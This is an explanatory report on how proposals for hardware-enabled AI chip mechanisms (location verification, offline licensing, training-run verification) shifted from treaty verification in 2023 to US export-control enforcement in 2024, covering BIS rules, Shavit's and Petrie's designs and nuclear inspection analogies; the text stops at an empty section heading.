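# How hardware-enabled AI governance moved from treaty verification to export-control enforcement

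## AI chips, export controls and mechanisms built into hardware

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in an AI chip, its server or its firmware (the low-level software that controls a device's hardware) that report or limit where or how the chip runs. Researchers have proposed them for treaty verification, to check that parties to an international agreement on AI computing comply. They have also proposed them for export-control enforcement, to detect, deter and punish shipments of controlled goods to forbidden places or users. In 2023 the most detailed design was for countries that wanted to check each other's compliance with limits on AI training. By 2025 the leading proposals were for catching smugglers who moved chips to China.

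### Why chips are a point of control

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. AI chips developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), image-drawing processors that researchers began using to train neural networks around 2010. Training means running huge amounts of data through a model and adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, along the way. One chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers split the work across thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. Training speed therefore depends on the speed of the links between chips as well as the speed of each chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical cluster for frontier models, the most capable of their time, at more than 100,000 H100s. The computing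 power used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year for a decade.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, built their case for governing AI through hardware on the fact that chips, unlike data and algorithms, can't be easily copied. A building full of processors that use a lot of power is hard to hide, a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, and an inspector can count chips and operations. Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC in Taiwan does most of the fabrication, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies critical manufacturing equipment. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them can leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

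Controls on computing power have limits. Sastry and colleagues concede that some dangerous specialized models need little of it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that as chips and algorithms improve, any given capability requires less hardware, so a government that wants to keep that capability out of reach has to keep widening its controls.

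### The export controls of 2022 and 2023

Export controls are federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders. Cremean (2026) places the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 at the center of the American system for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. According to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the auditing office of Congress, BIS is also mainly responsible for reviewing applications and issuing licences for dual-use technology. A licence permits an export that the rules would otherwise forbid. BIS announces in advance whether it expects to refuse applications, under a "presumption of denial", or grant them, under a "presumption of approval".

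On October 7, 2022, BIS brought AI chips under this system. It argued that China was using advanced computing for military decision-making, surveillance and the design of weapons, including nuclear weapons. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added two categories to the list of controlled goods, 3A090 for the chips themselves and 4A090 for computers and assemblies that contain them. Exporters now needed a licence to send either to China, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. The rule also applied to certain products made abroad with American technology or software, so it could cover chips shipped from a Taiwanese factory to China without entering the United States.

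A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two criteria. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to come to at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800.

The double test still allowed exports of chips with full arithmetic performance if their links were slightly slower. Within a year, BIS concluded that some chips outside the rule offered training capability nearly comparable to that of controlled chips. The October 2023 revision, which took effect that November, dropped link speed as a criterion, as the National Law Review noted. BIS kept the arithmetic score under the name "total processing performance" and added "performance density", which is roughly that score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

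| Category | A chip falls in it if it has |
|---|---|
| 3A090 (October 2022) | link speed of 600 GB/s or more, and a score of 4,800 or more |
| 3A090.a (October 2023) | total processing performance of 4,800 or more; or 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b (October 2023) | total processing performance from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

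The density threshold is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a few restricted ones. A chip that scores 1,600, a third of the main threshold, still falls in the top tier if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less. 3A090 does not cover chips that score below 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, so most gaming hardware is exempt.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also aimed to prevent diversion. Diversion is the movement of a chip from its declared buyer or country to a forbidden one, and smuggling is its deliberate form. BIS extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to dozens of other countries, though it presumed approval for most of them. It also required a licence for exports to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company operated. Public reporting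 had described Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad. Concern about diversion was therefore shaping American policy well before the proposals of 2025.

In the same document, BIS asked the public for ideas for hardware features that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train powerful models, and offered to exempt chips with such features from 3A090 and 4A090. Its example was a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips that could communicate with one another at full speed but could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte a second across the group's boundary. Each device would prove its membership with a cryptographic signature. The request concerned the size of a cluster, not its location. BIS was thus already interested in on-chip mechanisms in 2023, but as a way to permit more sales.

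The rules changed several more times from December 2024 onward, but the two category numbers remained. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, uses them to define the chips it covers, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

### How BIS loses sight of a chip

Most of BIS's control happens before a sale. Exporters check a buyer against the Entity List, the agency's list of restricted organizations, and apply for a licence where the rules require one. They must also look into "red flags", such as a customer whose stated use does not fit the product. The main tool after a sale is the end-use check, though Commerce OIG (2026), the Commerce Department's inspector general, also includes visits made before BIS grants a licence in this category, alongside verifications after shipment. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging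 Technology, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that leads also come from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, and companies that report their own violations.

These methods do catch smugglers, as federal indictments show, but they are poorly suited to the AI chip trade. Most of the chips are made outside the United States, where American officers have less power to watch or intervene. Designers such as Nvidia also often do not sell to the final user. A chip may pass from a server manufacturer to a distributor and then a reseller, and Feldgoise considers each handover an opportunity for diversion. CNAS describes the usual pattern as a lawful shipment to an approved buyer, followed by a complicated series of resales. The Entity List is weak against this because a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators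 may need years to expose it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is also short of money and staff. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the agency's funding had stayed mostly flat since 2010 while its national security work grew drastically, and that it could not afford enough checks abroad. The subcommittee counted 11 export control officers for the whole world, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*. The inspector general's audit found faults in how BIS picked risky shipments, recorded results and followed up on violations. Both inquiries dealt largely with goods reaching Russia, so they are only indirect evidence about AI chips, but they do show the general capacity of the agency that enforces the chip rules.

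CNAS concluded in December 2024 that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department had any reliable way to know who held an AI chip after export. The following June, CNAS (2025) proposed, among other remedies, requiring companies to notify BIS when a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, was still calling for meaningful checks on end users after sale.

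### Functions built into the chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism would make the chip itself a source of evidence. O'Gara and colleagues use the term broadly. The mechanism may be in a network card or switch instead of the processor, and it may need only a firmware update that uses existing security features. Such mechanisms are already common. Apple uses them to block unauthorized applications on the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. The US National Security Agency designed the Clipper chip of the 1990s with a back door for reading private communications. The chip never caught on, and it remains a cautionary example for any proposal for government-mandated functions in hardware.

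Three mechanisms matter most to the history that follows.

- **Location verification** is any method of checking where a chip is after its sale. In the ping-based version, a trusted server at a known place times the chip's reply to a signal, which bounds how far away the chip can be.
- **Offline licensing** is a design in which a chip stops or slows unless it holds a current, cryptographically signed licence. This licence is a piece of data that the chip reads, quite separate from an export licence, and the owner must obtain a new one when it runs out.
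- **Workload verification** means checking what computation chips have performed, for example whether they trained a model above an agreed size. The evidence can be as coarse as a signed count of operations or as fine as proof that a developer ran certain safety tests.

All three rely on the same few security components. The foundation is a private key, unique to each device, that the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. The private key must never leave the chip.

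A checker can use a signed challenge and response to verify that it is communicating with a particular chip. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns the number, and the checker tests the signature against the public key on file. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old answer will not pass.

A correct answer identifies the chip but does not show what software it is running, and a chip with altered firmware might sign false reports. Remote attestation addresses this by having the chip also sign a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which a distant checker can compare with the approved version. Firmware verification works earlier, at start-up, when the chip blocks any firmware that lacks the chip manufacturer's signature. An old version with a known flaw still carries a genuine signature, so rollback protection stores a version number that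 can only go up, and the chip rejects any firmware with a lower number. The licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe applies the same method to numbered licences, so that an owner cannot use one twice.

The weak point is the key, because an owner who read it out could load it onto a second device in a permitted country, and that device would answer every challenge while the real chip worked somewhere else. Chip security has traditionally protected a device's owner against outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and as much time as needed. CNAS notes that leading firms already ship many of the necessary features, but that commercial versions are generally not built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures that erase the keys when opened. However, most research on such protection concerns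 small, low-power devices like smart cards, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and has to shed the heat.

### What each purpose demands

If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, each government would need evidence about the chips in the other's data centers, but neither would want to reveal anything about its own military or commercial work. O'Gara and colleagues write that such states need mechanisms "that cannot be evaded by either side", because a party that suspects cheating has a reason to cheat first. Both sides must also believe the evidence, which is difficult when an American company designs the chips, signs the firmware and holds the list of public keys. Having several parties issue licences jointly might help, but O'Gara and colleagues leave this as an open research question. The evidence must also be complete, because a state could defeat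 the agreement by reporting honestly on most of its chips while hiding one large cluster.

Export-control enforcement requires less consent than treaty verification. The United States can make a mechanism a condition of sale, and Beijing does not have to accept the readings. But smugglers never agreed to the terms and will falsify whatever they can. BIS can still act on imperfect evidence. If a chip responds too slowly to rule out a forbidden location, regulators can assume it was diverted and investigate. Feldgoise describes similarly modest benefits from location verification, which would provide leads and raise smugglers' costs. A system that missed a large share of diverted chips could still be worth having for export enforcement, while the same miss rate could make a treaty fail.

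Enforcement is not always the easier engineering problem. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale with three kinds of opponent: those who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and do not care who finds out. A state that is cheating on a treaty it wants to preserve probably belongs in the second group. A Chinese company that already has smuggled chips may belong in the third, since American law has little power over it. Its indifference to discovery hardly matters for location verification, because a chip that stops responding has already revealed a problem, but offline licensing has to keep working while the company controls the chips.

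The same hardware could help enforce export controls or verify treaties. CNAS listed both stopping smuggling and supporting "future international agreements" among its uses, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location checks could one day support agreements on who may have advanced chips. Location checks also have some commercial appeal. If the United States could see where its chips were, it would have less reason to extend controls to countries that smugglers use as waypoints, and companies could keep selling there.

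## Using chips to verify international rules on AI training (2023)

In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the most detailed plan of its time for treaty verification. The title refers to a language model that the AI company DeepMind had trained the year before. A government could use the plan to enforce rules on AI developers inside its own borders, and countries could use it to check each other's compliance with a future agreement. In both cases Shavit wanted high confidence that nobody had used a large number of AI chips for a training run that broke the rules. He excluded consumer devices and tried to keep developers' models, data and settings confidential.

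A cap on the size of training runs is the simplest rule countries might agree on, but some rules would concern what happens during training. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives two examples. Developers might have to stop training a model once its hacking ability reached a set level on an objective test, or they might have to train models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behavior. To check compliance with either rule, an inspector has to know what the training run consisted of, not just how many operations the chips performed.

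### From the chip to the training record

Each training step changes a model's weights slightly, so their values depend on everything the developer has done to the model so far. A copy of the weights can therefore serve as a fingerprint of the run. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware on each AI chip occasionally copies the weights in the chip's working memory to long-term storage, where an inspector can retrieve them. A large run splits the model across many chips, so each chip saves only its own share. Occasional snapshots are enough because large runs last a long time. Training Google's PaLM model, for instance, occupied 6,000 chips for two months, by Baker's figures.

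An inspector would learn little from a snapshot alone, since it is a block of unlabeled numbers. The chip's owner must therefore keep a record of each run, called a training transcript in Shavit's proposal. It contains the training data, the settings (such as how far each step may move the weights) and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights that developers already save during large runs. For every snapshot, the owner must produce the transcript of the run it came from.

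The inspector tests that claim by repeating part of the training from an earlier checkpoint, using the recorded data and settings. The resulting weights should match the snapshot, but the inspector has to allow some tolerance because tiny irregularities in the hardware prevent any two runs from ending in identical weights.

Owners might fail to report a snapshot. To catch this, inspectors would physically examine randomly chosen chips and check that the owner had reported what is stored on them. Inspectors can only choose from chips they know about, so Shavit also proposed a directory of chip owners that would track each chip from the factory onward. He thought this was feasible because few companies make data center chips.

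A developer who trained a forbidden model on registered chips would then struggle to avoid detection. Hiding the snapshots would risk exposure at a random inspection. An honest transcript would reveal the violation, and a false one should fail the retraining test. Refusing to cooperate would itself suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

### Checking the record without handing over the model

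A leading model's weights and training data are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and some of the models would belong to armed forces. Shavit's scheme protects the weights and data with hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. The owner first gives inspectors only the hashes of the snapshots and the transcript, which commits the owner to one record of the training without revealing what it contains. The retraining test is the only step that uses the full data and weights, and the two sides run it on a computing cluster that both trust. The owner must be sure that no copy of the weights leaves the cluster, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged the result.

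Shavit defined the central problem of the retraining test but did not solve it. A dishonest owner might invent a transcript that still ends in the right weights. In the crudest version, the owner presents the finished model as the starting point and claims that training involved no steps. Cryptographers have general methods for proving that a computer ran a particular calculation, but these are far too slow for training a large model. Inspectors could instead repeat every run in full, but a government would need as much computing power for its audits as all AI developers combined.

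Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published a partial answer, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*. Their method first requires the developer to derive the model's starting weights and the order of its training data from a hash of the whole dataset, rather than choose them freely. Changing a single bit of the data then changes both, which makes it very hard to construct a false dataset that leads to weights the developer already has.

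Choi and colleagues' other main tool relies on the fact that a model performs unusually well on data it has just trained on, an advantage that then fades. If a checkpoint really came from a certain stretch of data, the model should do better on that stretch than on similar data the developer held back. They tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. By testing 1% of the data in each stretch, they could detect invented checkpoints. The same pattern exposed transcripts that joined two separate runs. The new tests would take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, plus the computing needed to retrain any stretch that looked suspicious.

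Secret additions to the data are harder to detect, and a state evading a treaty might well want to make them. Inspectors can't test a model's memory of data they have never seen. A large addition makes the weights move unusually far between two checkpoints, but Choi and colleagues acknowledged that a modest addition to a few stretches of training would escape notice. Their method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the training data does not exist in advance. They assumed the inspector could see the data and weights, and left confidentiality for later research. They presented the tests as an opening proposal and could not prove that the tests would withstand every attack.

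### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors could not examine every AI chip in a large country, but with random sampling they would not need to. The following example simplifies Shavit's calculation. Suppose that 1% of registered chips took part in a forbidden run. A chip picked at random then has a 99% chance of being innocent, and the chance that 300 such picks all turn up innocent chips is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore catch at least one guilty chip with probability

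1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips involved in a violation, not on the total number of chips. If that share is 1%, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding one, whether there are a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If the share is 0.1%, the chance falls to about 26%, and inspectors would need roughly 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

Baker gives a general formula for the number of chips to examine each year:

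F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here *p* is the desired probability of catching a violation, *M* is the number of chips that a serious violation requires, *N* is the number of chips in the pool, and *F* is the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the checks. If a violation takes 10,000 chips out of 600,000, inspectors need only about 140 checks for a 90% chance of catching it in a single round. In a deliberately extreme case that Baker tried, with 2.5 billion chips, the number rises to about 580,000. A violator could also do the same amount of training on fewer chips over a longer period, which would lower the share of chips involved in the violation. Shavit's version of the formula therefore accounts for the total computation in the run and the time available for it.

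The 95% chance of success in the simple example depends on generous assumptions. Every chip must be in the register, and the owner must not know in advance which ones the inspectors will pick. Every chip used in the forbidden run must still hold a snapshot from it, and the check must always detect that snapshot. If the check detected only half of the snapshots on the chips inspected, the chance of success would drop to about 78%. Inspectors must also pick each chip independently. If they saved on travel by checking 100 chips in each of three buildings, they could easily miss a run in a fourth. And if the forbidden run used only unregistered chips, inspectors would not find it no matter how many registered chips they checked.

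### What nuclear inspections suggest

Baker did most of his study as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. He wanted to know whether the obstacles to verifying an AI treaty were worse than those that states had already overcome in nuclear arms control. He looked at treaties to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. For each type of treaty, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. That record is encouraging but limited, because these systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating.

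Weaker systems did fail, and one failure is directly relevant to Shavit's directory of chip owners. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, originally concentrated on facilities that governments had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in buildings next to declared ones and nearly succeeded. The program became known only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Dozens of states then accepted additional protocols that let the agency investigate other sites.

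The agency has still depended on outside help to find secret facilities. It has investigated such facilities in four countries, and in three of them the lead came mainly or entirely from national intelligence services. Chip inspectors would have the same weakness. They could sample the declared chips flawlessly and never learn of an undeclared data center.

Baker worked out how inspectors might close this gap with methods borrowed from nuclear treaties. They would monitor output and purchases at chip factories, put cameras in warehouses and on transport, search for hidden data centers with satellites, and demand access to suspicious sites. At data centers, they would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. By his count, this would provide at least five layers of defense against secret stocks of chips and three against tampering. He stated that the plan was meant to show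 what precedent allows and was not a policy recommendation.

Shavit also found precedents for handling secrecy. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. A reliable version of his hashes and trusted cluster would similarly keep model weights secret during inspections.

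Baker's cost estimates were also fairly reassuring, though he called them extremely rough. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while the world then had between 100 and 1,000 large data centers, many of them without advanced AI chips. He estimated that, on very cautious assumptions, interruptions to computing would cost 0.006% of world output, compared with his estimate of 0.002% for nuclear inspections. These figures leave out the cost of designing the chips and running the snapshot system.

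Verifying rules on AI training differs from verifying nuclear agreements in several ways. Uranium enrichment releases particles that inspectors can detect at a distance, but AI training leaves no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to judge what a piece of software did. States negotiated nuclear verification after they had seen what the weapons could do. Some of the dangers of AI were still speculative in 2023, and Baker thought this made governments less willing to accept the burdens of verification. Verification is easier for chips in one respect, because the supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than the one for uranium.

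Baker's conclusion was "qualified optimism", which depended on substantial preparation. Researchers would have to develop secure, private and affordable ways to check chips. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could quickly expand later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems had all grown out of weaker ones.

### What was missing in 2023

The most basic requirement was an agreement to verify, and some prominent people in the field wanted governments to move toward one. In March 2023 leading AI researchers joined Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak in calling for a six-month pause on AI experiments. Two months later, OpenAI's leaders argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" to inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. They thought tracking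 computing and energy use could help make this workable. Others soon opposed the proposal, including Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*.

Governments committed themselves to much less. The United States and China, whose rivalry made verification necessary, both attended Britain's AI safety summit that November and are listed in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The participants resolved to identify risks of shared concern and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. They agreed on no limits to training and no inspections, so the declaration contained no rule that chips could help verify.

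The scheme also needed hardware that rival states would trust. Existing chips did not keep Shavit's snapshots and were poorly protected against tampering by their owners. China would also have objected to installing American-signed firmware designed to copy the weights of Chinese models, including military ones. Baker expected chip users to worry about both spying and sabotage, and nobody had yet built a version of the system that could reassure them.

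Building such a system would take years. Designers had to add the snapshot function to chips and protect it from tampering, and researchers had to solve the transcript problem for leading models, which were far larger than GPT-2. The work was still going on in 2025, when *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, described a scheme with six layers of verification. Meanwhile, companies kept selling chips without the new functions. *A New Model for Compute Center Verification*, by Curtis and Wyckoff, lists these older chips among the weaknesses of Shavit's plan, along with dangerous models small enough to train on modest hardware. The older chips would matter less as they aged and training runs grew, but a treaty signed soon after 2023 would have had to deal with them.

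Finally, no complete register of AI chips existed. The United States had no reliable way to track even its own chip exports, and a treaty register would also have needed to include chips made in China.

Curtis and Wyckoff saw Shavit's plan as a possible alternative to export controls. If China had been able to prove that it was training only the kinds of models both sides had agreed on, they argued, the United States might not have needed its October 2022 restrictions, and American companies could have kept selling in China. That argument depended on China's cooperation, whereas the first export-control proposals for on-chip mechanisms, in 2024, relied on the US government's power to set conditions of sale.

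## Export controls become the first intended use, and offline licensing is designed for them (2024)

In January 2024 two American research organizations published studies of on-chip mechanisms within ten days of each other, and both started from export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had invited proposals for such mechanisms in October 2023, when it offered exemptions from categories 3A090 and 4A090 for chips with suitable built-in limits. BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and asked what they would cost, how soon they could reach the market and whether anyone would buy them. A later notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) gave the public until January 17, 2024 to respond.

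### A new first purpose

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published its paper the day after the deadline. The subtitle begins "Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items Otherwise Classified", exactly as BIS's request does, and names the same two categories. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues introduce the idea of hardware-enabled governance mechanisms and set out to examine which export-control objectives these could serve, who might attack the mechanisms and how to protect them. They discussed two mechanisms, offline licensing and a "fixed set" of chips that can communicate quickly only with one another. RAND was working on the government's question about American exports, while Shavit had asked how states could check each other.

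Ten days earlier, in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers had called export-control enforcement an "especially promising near-term application" and listed future international agreements among the later ones. They described the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model OpenAI's leaders had suggested, as slow and complex, and hoped that on-chip mechanisms would let governments consider more flexible arrangements.

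In February, Sastry and colleagues suggested that governments could "digitize" their export controls. A small processor on each chip would hold a signed certificate, which the regulator would periodically renew and the manufacturer would administer. If the certificate expired, the chip would stop or slow down. The proposal is a short passage in a long survey that also covers an international chip registry and a scheme in which several parties must approve a risky training run, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorized person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues called hardware enforcement "highly speculative" and disagreed about which ideas were desirable. Their paper is weaker evidence of a change in purpose than the other two, though it uses export controls as its example of remote enforcement.

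Interest in treaty verification continued, often among the same people who worked on export controls. CNAS expected on-chip verification to widen the range of agreements that states could make. It also cited Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's method for checking training data as a possible way to enforce American reporting rules on foreign developers. Lennart Heim worked on both the RAND paper and the survey by Sastry and colleagues. Kulp later joined O'Gara and colleagues, who presented offline licensing as a way to support international cooperation. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* still described hardware as a promising route to "international AI governance".

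BIS's request also attracted groups whose main concern was the danger of AI itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on threats to human survival, argued for technical solutions in its *FLI Response to BIS* and announced its own project on on-chip governance. People who wanted safeguards on AI training now had a government agency asking for hardware proposals, provided they fitted its export rules.

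In July 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill with a section directing the Commerce Department to report back on the feasibility of on-chip mechanisms for export control. CNAS cited the section that December as a sign of interest among lawmakers.

### Why export controls came first

A treaty needed China's agreement, but BIS could act under existing law. It issued its October 2023 rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts such rules from the advance notice, public comment and delay usually required of federal regulations. BIS could therefore reward secure chips by changing its own rules. Its power over chips it had already allowed to be exported was less certain, which later mattered for offline licensing.

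The United States would still have needed some help from abroad. CNAS recommended talks with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, all friendly governments with important positions in the supply chain. If these few governments cooperated, every leading AI chip could carry the mechanisms, even without Beijing's approval.

CNAS also thought the existing controls were hard to enforce, since smugglers were already moving AI chips into China, and too broad. To be effective, they had to cover many countries, which cost American companies sales, annoyed partner governments and gave foreign manufacturers a reason to remove American parts from their products. A mechanism on the chip would let BIS restrict particular users and uses instead.

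Sastry and colleagues attributed the breadth of the controls to the government's lack of information. Officials cannot reliably tell what an exported chip is being used for, so they deny chips to whole countries and organizations because they consider the risk too high. These denials block harmless science along with military projects, and researchers from those countries may feel that the rules target them personally.

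These arguments concern two different problems, chip smuggling and overly broad export controls. To address smuggling, a mechanism has to work against a buyer who has already broken the law. Narrowing the controls requires a way for an honest buyer to give BIS the proof it needs to approve a sale it would otherwise refuse. Offline licensing appealed to people working on either problem.

### How a chip would use a licence

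RAND and CNAS had described offline licensing in general terms. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (April 2024), Petrie worked out the simplest version he thought a manufacturer could deliver quickly. His title is about export controls, but his abstract opens with preventing "unregulated training of potentially dangerous frontier AI models". The safety concern of 2023 remained, and export controls offered a way to act on it.

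To apply for a licence, the owner sends its chips' identity numbers to a regulator through a website or by email. The regulator can ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If it approves the application, it makes a small file for each chip containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator then signs the file with its private key.

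Petrie suggested that the manufacturer could deliver the licence files from its existing servers but should not decide who gets them, because refusing licences could bring it bad publicity. The owner can also carry a file to a chip that has no internet connection, which is why the method is called offline.

When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory and makes four checks:

- The identity number in the licence must be the chip's own.
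- The licence number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
- The allowance must be reasonable, which rules out a negative number.
- The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is stored inside the firmware.

If any check fails, the chip reports that it has no licence and does not compute. If all four pass, it permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. An owner who has stored the next one in advance should barely notice the interruption.

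An owner who switches the chip off loses whatever remains of the current licence. If the chip saved the remainder in ordinary memory, the owner could copy that memory, use up the licence and then restore the old copy.

Petrie measured use in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip has run. He only wanted to turn chips on or off. Shavit's snapshots would have let an inspector reconstruct how a developer trained a model, whereas a regulator who issues Petrie's licences learns nothing about the model. Petrie's design is therefore far simpler and far less intrusive, but it could not by itself verify a treaty that allowed some kinds of training and banned others.

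### How much computing a licence permits

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in about eight days, so a licence for 30 days of continuous work would need almost four times as many.

Suppose the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so one licence permits

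4 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^21 operations.

A cluster of 10,000 licensed chips can therefore perform about 10^25 operations in the month. The same cluster would need ten rounds of licences for a training run of 10^26 operations, and the regulator could refuse at each round. Petrie thought regulators could also use licensing in an emergency, by delaying licences for everyone if developers found very dangerous abilities in a new model.

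Suppose a smuggler diverts 1,000 of these chips ten days into the month. Each can perform about 7 × 10^20 operations in the remaining 20 days before it stops working. Together they can perform about 7 × 10^23, or 7% of what the full cluster does in a month.

The example assumes that the diverted chips receive no new licences, which is the scheme's most important assumption. Because a licence is a file, a front company in a permitted country could keep applying for licences for those chips and send the files to China, where the chips would accept them. Petrie acknowledged that smugglers could make false applications. He proposed unannounced inspections, after which the regulator would stop issuing licences for any chips it found missing. Offline licensing would let BIS shut down a diverted chip, but BIS would still have to detect the diversion.

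### Why existing chips might have been enough

Petrie rated the security features that his design would need:

| Feature | Its job in the licensing scheme | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Keeps the owner from loading altered firmware, or an old version with no licence check | High |
| Memory that survives power loss and resists changes by the owner | Records used licences and stores the chip's identity number | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
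| Remote attestation | Shows the regulator that the old firmware no longer runs and that the owner is using its licences, not hoarding them | Medium |
| Several separate usage meters | Exposes tampering when the readings disagree | Medium |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-proof parts | Leaves traces for inspectors, or destroys the chip during an attack | Medium |

Nvidia's product description for the H100 lists firmware verification and rollback protection. Rollback protection requires a secure place to store the oldest acceptable version number, so Petrie inferred that the H100 also had protected memory. If so, it already had everything he rated as highly important. Wired (2024) likewise reported that Nvidia's training chips came with secure cryptographic modules. It also described a November 2023 demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a start-up, used an Intel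 processor's security module to restrict unauthorized use of an AI model. The demonstration showed that the cryptography worked, but it controlled access to a model and did not switch off an AI chip.

Petrie did not know how much of the H100's protected memory was free, but guessed tens or hundreds of bits, each of which the chip can change only once. If every licence used up one bit, 60 spare bits would last five years with monthly licences but little more than one year with weekly ones. Short licences limit what a smuggler can do with a stolen chip, so a shortage of memory would weaken enforcement. Petrie's alternative has the chip send a new random request at each start and wait for the regulator to sign it. This needs no record of old licences, but it makes the system more complicated.

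Petrie estimated that a trial version of the licensing firmware would take three months and a sturdier one six, with deployment possible within a year. Nvidia had used firmware in 2021 to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming hardware, and Petrie thought licensing would probably be simpler because the chip would not have to recognize what kind of work it was doing. He called his estimate rough, and he based it on public documents because manufacturers do not publish the details of their chips.

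Petrie estimated that better-protected hardware would take two to four years. CNAS gave a similar estimate, 18 months to four years, for adequate physical security. Petrie wanted to start with firmware anyway. The files could keep the same format when the new hardware arrived, and the regulator would already have a working system for approving them.

Chips already sold posed a harder problem, because their owners would have to install the update. Petrie suggested compelling them by law where possible. Otherwise, BIS could make the update a condition for easy approval of future purchases, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. That would give honest companies a reason to comply, but a company in China with smuggled chips has no warranty or BIS approval to lose. It would keep the old firmware, so offline licensing could do little about chips that had already been smuggled.

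### Attacks on the licensing scheme

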